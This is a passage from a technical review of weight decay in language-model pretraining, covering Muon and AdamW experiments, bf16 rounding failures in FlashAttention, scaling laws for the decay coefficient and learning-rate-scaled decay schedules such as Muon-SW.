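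Numerical problems could still have played some part. Once a model has memorized its training text, it can keep lowering the training loss by enlarging its logits, so the logits may have grown much more in this run than in the others. Ni and colleagues recommend keeping decay partly because bf16 becomes coarse above 128, which could damage the logits before the softmax. But they measured parameter norms, not logits, and their runs on fresh text show no such damage.

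### Constant decay in larger Muon models

Arefin and colleagues also compared Muon without decay to Muon with a constant decay coefficient at four model sizes. They tried several coefficients for each size. The table gives the final validation loss with the best one:

| Parameters | Steps | Without decay | With constant decay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 3,200 | 3.3860 | 3.3768 | −0.0092 |
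| 405 million | 8,100 | 3.0537 | 3.0462 | −0.0075 |
| 1.4 billion | 28,000 | 2.6754 | 2.6743 | −0.0011 |
| 3.4 billion | 66,000 | 2.4832 | 2.4843 | +0.0011 |

At the two larger sizes, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance with one run per setting. Across five seeds at the smallest size, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.003. If larger models vary about as much, Moonshot's difference of 0.017 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

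Training length accounts for some of the gap between the two studies. All the runs in the table were about compute-optimal in length, a fifth as long as Moonshot's relative to model size. When Arefin and colleagues trained the smallest model for five times as long, the gain from constant decay rose from 0.009 to 0.012. They did not report this comparison for the larger models, where it would be more relevant to Moonshot's result. These models also normalized queries and keys.

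Weight decay can still help larger Muon models. When Arefin and colleagues trained models with 1.4 and 3.4 billion parameters, applying decay only during the first part of training lowered the final loss more than any constant coefficient they tried.

### Why early comparisons mislead

One of those runs shows how misleading an early comparison can be. Arefin and colleagues applied decay to the 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44% of training. When they switched it off, the loss was 0.26 higher than in the run without decay, a deficit more than ten times as large as the one Moonshot saw at step 24,000. The decayed run's loss fell below the other's only after 73% of training and finished 0.028 lower.

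In several other experiments, the ranking also reversed late in training. Boreiko, Bu and Zha found in *Towards Understanding Orthogonalization in Muon* that λ = 0.1 gave a higher loss than smaller coefficients for the first 80% of training and a lower loss after that. They attribute the late advantage to the tighter limit that stronger decay places on the spectral norm. The Chinchilla team had earlier seen AdamW overtake Adam about 80% of the way through training.

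In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven separately tuned optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, mostly at one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell. In one example, changing only the weight decay coefficient made the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. They kept the parameters in float32 and used bf16 only for layer outputs, so updates lost to rounding in the weights cannot have caused this.

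Wen and colleagues recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training, and they criticize Moonshot for relying on intermediate checkpoints. Moonshot compared Moonlight with its AdamW counterpart after 1.2 trillion of the planned 5.7 trillion tokens, before the learning rate had fallen very far. This criticism applies much less to Moonshot's weight decay experiment, because Moonshot followed those runs to step 66,000.

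Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that missing decay only partly explains why Muon's advantage shrank at Moonshot. They tuned the decay coefficient for each optimizer and found decay essential for the best results, but Muon's speedup over AdamW still fell from as much as 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

The late reversals have at least two causes. Decay keeps the relative steps large, and large steps keep the loss somewhat high until the learning rate falls near the end, so a comparison before then makes decay look worse than it would afterward. But a falling learning rate cannot explain the reversal in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, because the rate stayed constant until 90% of training. In that model, the weights were only 12–16% as large as in the undecayed run when decay stopped, and 60–66% as large by the end. As they grew, the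 relative steps shrank and the loss fell.

For the same reason, Moonshot's curves do not show that a shorter run should omit decay. Muon without decay was ahead at step 24,000, but the run continued for more than 40,000 further steps. In a run planned to end at step 24,000, the learning rate would have fallen by then, which could have removed much of the disadvantage of decay. Arefin and colleagues' compute-optimal runs were short relative to model size, yet constant decay still lowered the final loss of the two smaller models.

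## GPT-2 trained in bf16 and in float32

To test whether coarse rounding harms training without weight decay, D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 in bf16 and in float32, changing only the number format. In these experiments, first posted in 2023, the bf16 runs without decay failed at settings where float32 training was stable.

### The set-up

The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each run took 50,000 AdamW steps with 256 sequences per batch. The learning rate rose for 400 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, scaled the gradient down to a norm of 1 whenever its norm exceeded 1.

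Most runs used sequences of 256 tokens to save computation and trained on 3.3 billion tokens in total. The comparison of number formats used GPT-2's full context length of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 13 billion tokens. This is about 106 tokens per parameter, close to the 125 in Moonshot's experiment.

D'Angelo and colleagues describe the runs as mixed-precision training in their code repository, though they once refer to bf16 "weight precision". The code builds on nanoGPT, a training program that keeps float32 weights during mixed-precision training, so the failures did not come from weight updates lost to rounding.

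### Divergence at a learning rate of 0.001

The table shows the results at the full context length. The last column is an estimate from the noise model that fitted Ding's measurements, not a measurement by D'Angelo and colleagues.

| Format | Peak learning rate | Decay coefficient | Result | Estimated weight RMS halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.001 | 0 | diverges late with every seed | 0.14 |
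| float32 | 0.001 | 0 | stable | 0.14 |
| bf16 | 0.0006 | 0 | stable, higher final loss | 0.08 |
| bf16 | 0.001 | 0.1 | stable, lower final loss | 0.06 |

D'Angelo and colleagues used three random seeds. In the failing runs, the loss jumped late in training despite clipping and, unlike many loss spikes, which are temporary, never recovered.

The float32 run used the same learning rate and also had no weight decay, so its weights should have grown about as much, but the growth did no comparable damage in float32. In bf16, lowering the learning rate and adding weight decay both worked, and both keep the weights smaller. Weight decay worked better because it allowed the higher learning rate, which gave a lower final loss.

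The failure also depended on sequence length. D'Angelo and colleagues write that the longer context was "crucial" for seeing divergence at moderate learning rates, but do not explain why. The repository's commands for the bf16 runs set the learning rate to 0.0006, at which the published runs were stable, so running them unchanged may not reproduce the divergence.

### The effective learning rate of sign-based updates

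In a second experiment, D'Angelo and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefit of decay by changing only the learning rate. They needed a formula for how decay alters the effective learning rate, and derived it for sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss. With decay, its update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · sign(g)

where g is the gradient. Taking the factor (1 − ηλ)‖w‖ out of the right-hand side gives

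w ← (1 − ηλ)‖w‖ · [ w/‖w‖ − η/((1 − ηλ)‖w‖) · sign(g) ]

The factor in front changes only the length of the weight vector, while the bracket determines its direction. Because ηλ is tiny, the coefficient of the gradient's signs in the bracket is almost exactly η/‖w‖. Decay therefore affects the direction almost entirely by changing ‖w‖.

This description is complete only if the signs of the gradient depend on the direction of the weights and not on their length, as in a scale-invariant network. GPT-2 is not fully scale-invariant, but D'Angelo and colleagues observed that its gradient norm was higher when its weight norm was lower, as it would be in a scale-invariant network.

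For plain gradient descent, the corresponding formula is η/‖w‖², because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. If the weights are twice as large without decay, the learning rate must double to match η/‖w‖ and quadruple to match η/‖w‖². When D'Angelo and colleagues used η/‖w‖² with AdamW, the runs diverged very early, even in float32.

### Reproducing a decayed run without decay

D'Angelo and colleagues recorded η/‖w‖ during runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, at a context length of 256. They then trained without decay and adjusted the learning rate so that η/‖w‖ followed the recorded values. In float32, the loss curves matched those of the runs with decay throughout training. In bf16, the adjusted runs diverged midway.

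The adjusted runs are a harder test of bf16 than ordinary training without decay, because a higher learning rate makes the weights grow faster, which requires a still higher learning rate. For a fully scale-invariant network, this effect can be calculated from the update rule. Dividing the decayed weights by the product of all the shrinkage factors so far, (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…, gives the weights of an undecayed run, which point in the same direction at every step. At λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0006, the undecayed weights would be 3.5 times as large as the decayed ones halfway through training and 5.2 times as large at the end. The undecayed run's learning rate would peak at about 0.0012 near step 20,000, twice the peak of the original schedule. GPT-2's actual values will differ, but the calculation makes a failure midway through training plausible.

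In 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues repeated this matching experiment with a newer model, a Llama of the same size, and the float32 result held. They reached the same conclusion when they reversed the experiment, adjusting a decayed run to follow an undecayed one.

### Why decay looks worse early and better at the end

At a context length of 256, the runs with decay had a higher loss than the run without it for much of training and a lower loss at the end, as in Moonshot's experiment with Muon. D'Angelo and colleagues explain the reversal with a standard bound for gradient descent on linear regression at a constant learning rate:

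excess loss ≲ (1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

The excess loss is the loss after t steps minus its minimum. The first term, the bias, reflects how much of the initial distance between the weights w₀ and the optimum w* remains. The constant μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. The second term, the variance, comes from gradient noise of strength σ².

A higher learning rate reduces the bias but raises the variance. If ημ is 0.0001, about 13.5% of the bias term is left after 20,000 steps. Doubling the learning rate leaves 1.8% but doubles the variance. Lowering the learning rate afterwards reduces the variance without undoing the reduction in bias.

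Weight decay acts like the higher learning rate here because it keeps η/‖w‖ larger. The extra noise hides the extra progress until the schedule lowers the learning rate.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this by continuing training from intermediate checkpoints at a very low learning rate (0.00001 in the repository's commands). A model with a higher loss than another at the checkpoint could end up with the lower loss after this extra training. Averaging the weights over many steps, which also removes noise, made the loss gap between runs with different decay coefficients much smaller than it was in the raw losses.

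Linear regression is a very simple model of a transformer, so the bound only makes the explanation plausible. Liu, Zheng and colleagues have stronger evidence. Their loss formula has the same two parts, a term that falls as the effective learning rate adds up over training and a noise term that depends mainly on recent values of that rate. They fitted the formula to four runs with and without decay, then used it to predict the loss in two runs that held the weight norm fixed. The typical error was 0.021, compared with 0.25 when the formula used the ordinary learning rate.

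They also found that a larger weight norm can be useful late in training. In one run, they made the norm match that of a run with λ = 0.3 at first and then grow faster, which lowered the effective learning rate more steeply towards the end. The final loss was lower than in the λ = 0.3 run.

Weight decay lowers the loss only slightly in models of this size. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), the best decay coefficient lowered the validation loss of a 130-million-parameter model from 3.112 to 3.096. That improvement is small compared with the harm from a divergence in bf16, which ruins the run.

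### An L2 penalty has the same effect on the loss

D'Angelo and colleagues also replaced decoupled weight decay with an L2 penalty, saw the same improvement in training loss, and concluded that the improvement does not require decoupling. Weight decay helped SGD with momentum in a similar way, so the effect does not depend on Adam's rescaling of the gradient either.

This weakens the practical case for decoupling in language models, at least as a way to lower the loss. In theory, an L2 penalty in Adam is objectionable because its strength varies with the size of the gradients. In GPT-2, this unevenness evidently did little harm once the coefficient suited the model, but finding a suitable coefficient may take more effort. The repository lists seven values between 0.000001 and 0.001. These are all far below the usual 0.1 for decoupled decay because Adam divides the L2 penalty by the typical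 gradient size, which is small.

The L2 experiments used the short context length, at which ordinary runs without weight decay did not show the late divergence. Whether an L2 penalty would also prevent the bf16 failure at 1,024 tokens remains untested. It should help if limiting the size of the weights prevents the failure.

### How much the comparison can show

The design's strength is that it varies precision independently of the learning rate and weight decay. Under the same schedule, training diverges in bf16 but not in float32, so rounding must be part of the cause. Weight growth also lowers the effective learning rate, which is the usual objection to evidence about growth, but that cannot explain the difference between the two precisions.

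Switching between bf16 and float32 changes the rounding in many operations at once. D'Angelo and colleagues did not switch the operations to float32 one at a time, or report attention logits or the size of layer outputs, so their results are compatible with errors in attention, the residual stream or the output layer.

The precision setting may also have changed the attention algorithm. With recent versions of PyTorch, nanoGPT uses FlashAttention by default, but FlashAttention does not accept float32 inputs. If the bf16 runs used FlashAttention, the float32 run had a different attention kernel as well as finer rounding.

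The models were also small, and D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for truly large experiments. GPT-2 is an old design and, unlike many newer models, does not normalize queries and keys. Three seeds are enough to show that the failure is not a rare accident in this model, but not enough to estimate how often larger models would fail.

### Tracing the failure to one product

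Users of nanoGPT had been reporting sudden bf16 failures since 2023. Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao investigated one such failure in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*. They used the same model, data, context length and peak learning rate (0.001) as D'Angelo and colleagues, also without weight decay, but their batches were twice as large. The loss exploded after several thousand steps. They recorded the order of the training data in a failing run and reused it, so that every later run trained on the same batches.

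They then changed one part of the computation at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention without splitting the sequence into blocks | fails |
| FlashAttention in layer 2 only, standard attention elsewhere | fails |
| Standard attention in layer 2 only | stable |
| Attention output in float32 for six of the 12 heads | stable |
| Only the product of attention weights and values in float32 | stable |

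Using standard attention in a single layer was enough to keep the run from failing, even though the rest of the model still used bf16. This rules out the residual stream and the output layer as the main cause of the failure here.

The product matters because FlashAttention saves its rounded result and uses it again in the backward pass. There, the kernel takes the dot product of each token's attention output with the gradient of that output. An error in this number shifts the gradients of all the token's attention logits and adds an error to the gradient of the query matrix. Summed over tokens, it has the form

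error ∝ Σ e_T · k_T x_Tᵀ

where e_T is the error in token T's dot product, k_T is the average key weighted by attention, and x_T is the token's input to the layer.

Such errors would mostly cancel if e_T were positive as often as negative, but Qiu and Yao found that its sum over tokens was consistently positive in the 100 steps they tracked before the failure. The matrices k_T x_Tᵀ were also similar across tokens and steps. The errors therefore pushed the query matrix in nearly the same direction each time, and its spectral norm grew until training failed.

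The bias arose when two or more attention logits tied for the largest in their row. The kernel subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, so each tied token gets a weight of exactly 1 before normalization. Summing the value vectors with these weights produced the one-sided rounding errors described earlier, which made the attention output too negative.

Qiu and Yao's fix is to subtract a larger number whenever there is a tie. This leaves the result unchanged in exact arithmetic but keeps every weight below 1. GPT-2 then trained in bf16 for 600,000 steps with AdamW and no decay, twelve times as long as D'Angelo and colleagues' runs. A medium-sized GPT-2 was stable for 100,000 steps.

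Weight decay is therefore not the only way to make this model stable in bf16. D'Angelo and colleagues very likely saw the same failure, but nobody has applied the fix to their exact runs.

How decay prevents the failure is less clear. It gradually removes the accumulated push on the query matrix, but at a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1 this takes about 10,000 steps. In Qiu and Yao's run, which failed after roughly 6,600 steps, decay would have reduced a steady push by only about a quarter. That may be enough if the growth is self-reinforcing. Decay may also act earlier, by keeping queries and keys small enough that ties and large logits are rare. Measuring ties in runs with and without decay would help decide between these explanations.

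### A larger model without decay

Chen, Dong and colleagues also used no weight decay when they trained a 450-million-parameter model with FlashAttention-3 in 2026. They repeated the whole run with different attention computations and changed nothing else, which tests more directly whether growth or rounding comes first. After 33.6 billion tokens, the queries and keys in the worst layer had an RMS of 213 and 240 in the original run, compared with 2 and 3 in the run with float32 attention.

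So the extreme queries and keys resulted mainly from inaccurate gradients, not from ordinary weight growth without decay. This reverses the simplest account, in which weights grow first and bf16 then fails to represent the outputs. However, the run took fewer than 12,000 steps, which leaves little time for slow growth. It also used one seed and an unusual design in which each layer takes a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues did not test whether decay would have prevented the failure.

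Qiu and Yao's fix works for GPT-2 but failed in this model, which has larger logits. When two or more logits tie for the largest, their code subtracts twice that value, so if the largest logit is 30, the largest exponential is e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. The code treats any sum of exponentials below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, which corrupts the attention output. Training stalled at a loss of about 2.3, and Chen, Dong and colleagues stopped it after 13.2 billion tokens.

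### Other causes of divergence

bf16 can also cause failures outside attention gradients. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a language model's answers and another usually computes the updates, and rounding makes them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that most of the bf16 methods it compares eventually collapsed, after this mismatch had grown. Runs in fp16, with its finer spacing, were much more stable. For updates lost because the weights themselves are stored in bf16, *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) confirms that stochastic rounding largely solves the problem.

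Some runs diverge in bf16 for reasons that have little to do with rounding. Chen, Dong and colleagues trained a standard 102-million-parameter transformer from three random initializations and raised the learning rate fourfold. All three runs became unstable, with gradient norms in the thousands. At the highest peak in one run, recomputing the attention gradients in float32 changed the total gradient norm only from 4,914 to 4,989. Without such a check, or a full float32 run like that of D'Angelo and colleagues, divergence in bf16 is weak evidence that bf16 caused it.

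## Sweeps: how strong decay should be and how it should change during a run

Most of the experiments so far compared λ = 0.1 with no decay. But the effect of decay also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so λ = 0.1 can be weak decay in one run and strong decay in another. Researchers look for the best strength with sweeps, in which they train the same model many times with different values of one or two settings.

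### The weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, start from the running average of past updates that also explains the hard limit on the weights. At a constant learning rate, once the initial weights have faded, the weights after step t are

W_t ≈ (1/τ) Σ e^(−(t−s)/τ) · (−U_s/λ), with τ = 1/(ηλ)

where U_s is the update at step s and the sum runs over all steps up to t. The memory τ is the number of steps over which the average effectively extends. An update from τ steps ago counts 37% as much as the newest one, and an update from 3τ steps ago only 5%. In the worked example, with η = 0.00042 and λ = 0.1, the memory is about 24,000 steps.

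The best memory is long enough that noise in the most recent batches doesn't dominate the weights, but short enough to drop updates from when the model was much worse. We can search for it by sweeping λ at a fixed learning rate.

Doubling the learning rate η and halving λ leaves the memory unchanged, and for scale-invariant weights the two settings are nearly equivalent once the weights have settled. Wang and Aitchison prove that in a fully scale-invariant network the equivalence is exact from the first step if the run with the doubled learning rate also starts from weights twice as large and uses half the small constant ε. Real networks are not fully scale-invariant, but the result explains why η and λ can often partly replace each other in sweeps.

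### More data and wider models

Wang and Aitchison measured the memory in epochs, or passes over the data, and found that its best value hardly changed as the dataset grew. Doubling the dataset doubles the number of steps per epoch, so at a fixed learning rate and batch size the best λ is halved.

Experiments with two kinds of image classifier used subsets of ImageNet, ranging from 80 images per class to the full 1.28 million images, and values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. The best λ fell steeply as the subsets grew, while the best memory, measured in epochs, stayed fairly stable. A 124-million-parameter GPT trained for about four epochs on a quarter, half and all of OpenWebText showed the same pattern, though with only one random seed per setting.

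Wider models need a larger weight decay coefficient, λ. Developers often tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a larger one with μP (maximal update parametrization), which makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. If λ stays the same, the weights of a model twice as wide retain past updates for twice as many steps. Wang and Aitchison found that the best learning rate then no longer transferred between widths, and that increasing λ in proportion to the width restored the transfer.

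This adjustment also keeps layer outputs from growing with width. At a fixed memory, the typical weight is proportional to 1/λ, so doubling the width and λ halves the weights. Each output then sums twice as many terms, each half as large. If the weights are aligned with their inputs, as they tend to be after training, the output stays the same size.

### A scaling law for language models

Language models usually see their text only once, so epochs are not a useful unit for them. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured the memory as a fraction of the whole run instead:

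memory fraction = B / (ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, D is the total number of training tokens, and η is the peak learning rate. The experiments covered about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, all trained with AdamW and μP on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter.

For a given model and dataset, the best memory fraction did not depend on the batch size. A larger batch means fewer steps, so the best λ grew in proportion to the batch size. This proportionality held up to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches do little to reduce the number of steps needed.

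The best fraction did depend on the number of training tokens per parameter. It was about 1 at one token per parameter and fell roughly as one over the square root of that number, which gives 0.2 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.03 at 1,000. The law also held for larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues had left out of the fit, including a 3.3-billion-parameter model that took about 1,000 times the computation of the smallest one.

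This contradicts Wang and Aitchison's rule, which keeps the fraction constant. If the same model trains on 16 times as much data with the same batch size and learning rate, their rule cuts λ to a sixteenth, while the law of Bergsma and colleagues cuts it only to about a quarter. For text seen once, the evidence for Bergsma and colleagues' law is much stronger.

Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that training does not fully fit the moving-average view, because each update depends on the current weights, whereas the inputs to an ordinary moving average do not depend on the average. They keep the view because its predictions agree with their experiments.

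### Tuning the decay coefficient or the learning rate

Since the memory depends on the product ηλ, a developer could adjust it through either factor. Bergsma and colleagues compared the two options in a 610-million-parameter model. The table gives validation losses for some of their batch sizes, in sequences of 2,048 tokens:

| Batch size | Default η, λ = 0.1 | Tuned η, λ = 0.1 | Default η, tuned λ |
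|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Tuning λ gave the lower loss at six of the eight batch sizes tested. Most of the differences are small, and repeated runs of the smallest model had a standard deviation of up to 0.003, so the table mainly shows that tuning λ alone is enough.

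The learning rate also had a ceiling, above which the loss spiked and did not recover. At large batch sizes, raising λ could therefore shorten the memory enough, but raising η could not. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate combined with weak decay produces large weights, which destabilize training, especially in low precision. They cite earlier work for this, including the GPT-2 experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues, but did not vary the number format themselves.

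### Is 0.1 a good value?

In the table, λ = 0.1 is best only at 252 sequences per batch. The memory at that setting is about 4,900 of 23,400 steps, or 21% of the run, which is exactly the law's value for 20 tokens per parameter. By the linear rule, the best λ would be about 0.025 at 63 sequences and 0.8 at 2,016.

The default of 0.1 may have survived across very different model sizes partly by luck. If models grow only in width and the number of tokens, D, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, then under μP the law makes the best λ proportional to the batch size divided by the width. Bergsma and colleagues found that the batch size with the lowest loss grows as about D^0.4 and the critical batch size as about D^0.5. Developers who follow either rule would therefore increase the batch size almost in proportion to the width, which keeps the best λ nearly constant.

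They do not cancel when a model trains for much longer than the compute-optimal length, which is now common. At its peak learning rate, Moonlight's memory was about 24,000 of 175,000 steps, or 14% of the run. Under the law, it should be about 5% if all 16 billion parameters count and 2% if only the 3 billion active ones do. By this standard, Moonlight's λ of 0.1 was three to seven times too low. This calculation extrapolates the law, which comes from AdamW and models without experts, and Bergsma and colleagues used a single learning-rate schedule and never swept all combinations of η and λ. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that λ = 0.1 is strong decay in such a run.

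### A preferred norm for the output layer

In these sweeps, the best λ is the one that gives the lowest loss. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a weight size that the best runs share. They trained more than 2,000 models with Scion, a relative of Muon that fixes the size of each layer's update in a norm chosen for that layer. They measured the size of the output layer's weights by the largest logit the layer can produce from an input with an RMS of 1.

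As the training data increased from 2 billion to 137 billion tokens, the run with the lowest loss always ended with an output norm of about 128. For models up to 12 times wider or 32 times deeper, that norm was about 170. Runs that ended with a norm well below or above the best value had higher losses.

Weights can therefore be too small as well as too large, but this finding is not enough to choose the training settings. For any amount of data, every batch size reaches the preferred norm at some learning rate, but only one combination of batch size and learning rate gives the lowest loss. Filatov and colleagues therefore call the preferred norm necessary but not sufficient for the lowest loss. When they lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, as most large runs do, the loss became much less sensitive to the norm.

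The main runs had no weight decay, so the output norm grew throughout training, and only a lower learning rate could keep it near 128 in a longer run. Weight decay is another way to limit the norm. These runs do not show whether the preferred norm would be the same with decay, or whether the norm causes the low loss or is only correlated with it.

A norm of 128 is not a serious problem for bf16, because a logit gets that large only if the final hidden vector points exactly along one token's row of the matrix.

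### Why constant decay shrinks the weights late in training

A sweep usually gives each run one fixed value of λ. But the learning rate falls during the run, and the equilibrium norm falls with it, in proportion to √(η/λ) when gradient noise dominates. If the learning rate drops to a tenth of its peak, the equilibrium RMS in the worked example drops from 0.046 to 0.014.

Smaller weights rotate further with each update, so their shrinkage partly offsets the learning-rate schedule. The angle per step is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduces the angle only to about a third of its previous value.

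Aaron Defazio's *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* examines this effect through the gradients. Gradients of scale-invariant weights grow as the weights shrink, and in a 120-million-parameter language model, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of a long run. Defazio shows that the ratio of gradient size to weight size first approaches its equilibrium value, then tracks it, and finally climbs steeply as the learning rate nears zero. In the last stage, the weights no longer keep up with the equilibrium, because decay slows along with the learning rate.

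Separating decay from the learning rate altogether would make matters worse. If each step removed a constant fraction of the weights, the equilibrium norm would be proportional to η itself and would fall tenfold instead of threefold. Defazio instead lowers λ together with the learning rate:

λ_t = λ · η_t / η_max

Here η_max is the peak learning rate. Each step now shrinks the weights by a fraction λη²/η_max. The ratio η/λ_t stays constant during the run, and so does the equilibrium norm. The angle per step becomes proportional to η, so the learning-rate schedule has its full effect.

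Defazio tested the rule by training the 120-million-parameter model with AdamW on 200 billion tokens, after sweeping the learning rate separately for each version. The corrected version had a clearly lower loss, and most of the late rise in the gradient norm disappeared. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the rise. In a ResNet-50 image classifier, the correction removed the steep rise at the end but left a slow increase over the whole run, which the theory does not explain.

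### Three arguments for one rule

Jason Chuan-Chih Chou and Apte later arrived at the same formula for different reasons, and the reasons determine where it should apply.

Defazio's argument requires gradients to be perpendicular to the weights, as they are in layers directly followed by normalization. Few transformer layers are directly followed by normalization, but the experiment applied the correction to every linear layer except the output layer and it worked, so the argument is probably too narrow.

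Chou, in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, assumes only that updates eventually become independent of the weights, apart from the overlap that momentum creates. With u for the RMS of an update and β for the momentum, the equilibrium RMS r is then given by

r² = ηu²(1 + β) / (2λ(1 − β))

The formula doesn't depend on normalization layers or on how the optimizer computes its updates, so the correction should work for any optimizer with decoupled decay. A developer can also choose a target norm and calculate λ from it. Chou keeps constant decay for layers whose updates stay correlated with the weights.

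The formula suggests that momentum raises the effective learning rate by a factor of √((1 + β)/(1 − β)). Chou checked this in an image transformer trained with Scion. As β varied from 0.5 to 0.99, the best learning rate changed considerably, but the best effective learning rate stayed within a factor of two. Reducing momentum during training could replace most of the usual fall in the learning rate without losing accuracy. In a 124-million-parameter language model, corrected weight decay gave steadier weight and gradient norms and better performance.

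Apte gives a third reason, which concerns where training ends up. Constant decay can pull the weights away from the minimum of the loss for good. Take a single weight w and the loss (a/2)(w − c)², with its minimum at w = c. Gradient descent with constant decay stops moving when the gradient and the decay cancel:

a(w − c) + λw = 0, so w = ac/(a + λ)

With a = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight stops 9% short of the minimum, no matter how long training lasts. If the loss is flatter, with a = 0.1, the weight stops halfway to the minimum.

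Corrected decay avoids this because its pull is proportional to η², while the gradient's pull is proportional to η. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, for example, the sum of all η grows without limit, so the gradient can move the weight any distance. But the sum of all η² stays finite, and the influence of decay fades. Apte uses this to prove that gradient descent with corrected decay reaches the minimum of a strongly convex loss. The guarantee for Muon is weaker. The gradient becomes small on average, down to a floor set by noise, and the proof assumes that the weights stay bounded, which decay is supposed to ensure.

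These proofs apply to endless training with a learning rate that falls to zero. Real runs are finite and often end with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, so the proofs don't show how much constant weight decay hurts a language model.

### Muon-SW

Apte named the version of Muon with this rule Muon-SW, for scaled weight decay, and compared it with ordinary Muon in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer had eight experts, and two of them processed each token. The models trained on 600 to 650 tokens per active parameter, a ratio similar to that of recent large models. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of its peak. The table gives the best validation loss of each run and, in the last column, how many fewer steps Muon-SW needed to match ordinary Muon's best loss.

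| Parameters | Tokens | Muon | Muon-SW | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 18 billion | 3.350 | 3.297 | 22% |
| 265 million | 58 billion | 2.971 | 2.915 | 28% |
| 520 million | 117 billion | 2.799 | 2.754 | 27% |
| 932 million | 197 billion | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29% |

These are large gains for a one-line code change. Moonshot's runs with and without decay differed by only 0.017. Apte points out that the saving in steps tends to grow with model size. The gap in loss does not grow; it is 0.053 and 0.056 in the two smaller models and 0.045 in the two larger ones.

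In the largest model, the weight RMS settled at about 0.16 with Muon-SW. With ordinary Muon, which used constant decay, it fell by roughly 60% from its early peak and ended at 0.029. At the end of training, an update of the same size was therefore more than five times as large relative to the weights with ordinary Muon as with Muon-SW. Muon-SW may have done better simply because its relative steps became small enough for the loss to settle, which would be consistent with the experiments of Liu, Zheng and colleagues on the effective learning rate.

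### Would a retuned baseline close the gap?

Both versions used λ = 0.1, and Apte reports no sweep of λ for either. Apte chose the learning rates by extrapolating from short AdamW sweeps to longer runs. Ordinary Muon might therefore have done better with other settings.

The law of Bergsma and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much retuning λ would help. Under μP, most matrices in the largest model trained at a quarter of the quoted learning rate of 0.0048, so the memory of ordinary Muon was about 8,300 of 376,000 steps, or 2.2% of the run. By the law, it should be 3.5% if only active parameters count and about 6% if all do, which would mean that λ was two to three times too high. Bergsma and colleagues found that correcting a λ that was off by a factor of four lowered the loss of their 610-million-parameter model by 0.007 to 0.016. If Muon behaves similarly, retuning λ would close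 perhaps a third of the gap.

The final learning rate could matter more. Under constant decay, lowering the learning rate to a tenth reduces the angle per step only to about a third, so ordinary Muon may have finished with steps that were still too large. Lowering the learning rate to zero, as Bergsma and colleagues did, would test constant decay more fairly.

The published weight sizes also differ more than expected. At the peak learning rate, the two rules should remove the same fraction of the weights, and a cosine schedule stays close to its peak for the first tenth of the run. Both runs should therefore have reached about the same weight RMS early on. But ordinary Muon's weight RMS fell 60% to 0.029, which implies a peak of only about 0.07, less than half of Muon-SW's 0.16.

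One explanation may be that Muon-SW divided by the quoted peak rate of 0.0048 even for matrices trained at a quarter of that rate. Its decay would then have been four times weaker than ordinary Muon's from the start. With that difference, Chou's formula predicts an RMS of 0.17 for Muon-SW and, for ordinary Muon, an RMS that peaks at 0.085 and ends at 0.027. All three values are close to the reported sizes. This is only an inference from published figures, but if it is correct, the larger models' runs differed in the strength of decay as well as its schedule.

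The smallest model doesn't have this problem because its matrices trained at the full quoted rate, and Muon-SW still saved 22% of the steps there. Arefin and colleagues found that temporary decay beat every constant coefficient in their two largest models, which is independent evidence that timing matters. A well-tuned baseline would probably narrow Muon-SW's lead but not eliminate it.

### Larger weights at the end of training

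Corrected decay protects less than constant decay. When λ_t falls to a tenth of its initial value, the hard limit on the weights rises tenfold. In Apte's runs the weights did not drift towards the higher limit, and an RMS of 0.16 is harmless in bf16. The smaller relative updates are also harmless if the optimizer applies them to master weights. In a run that stores its weights only in bf16, rounding would discard more of these updates.

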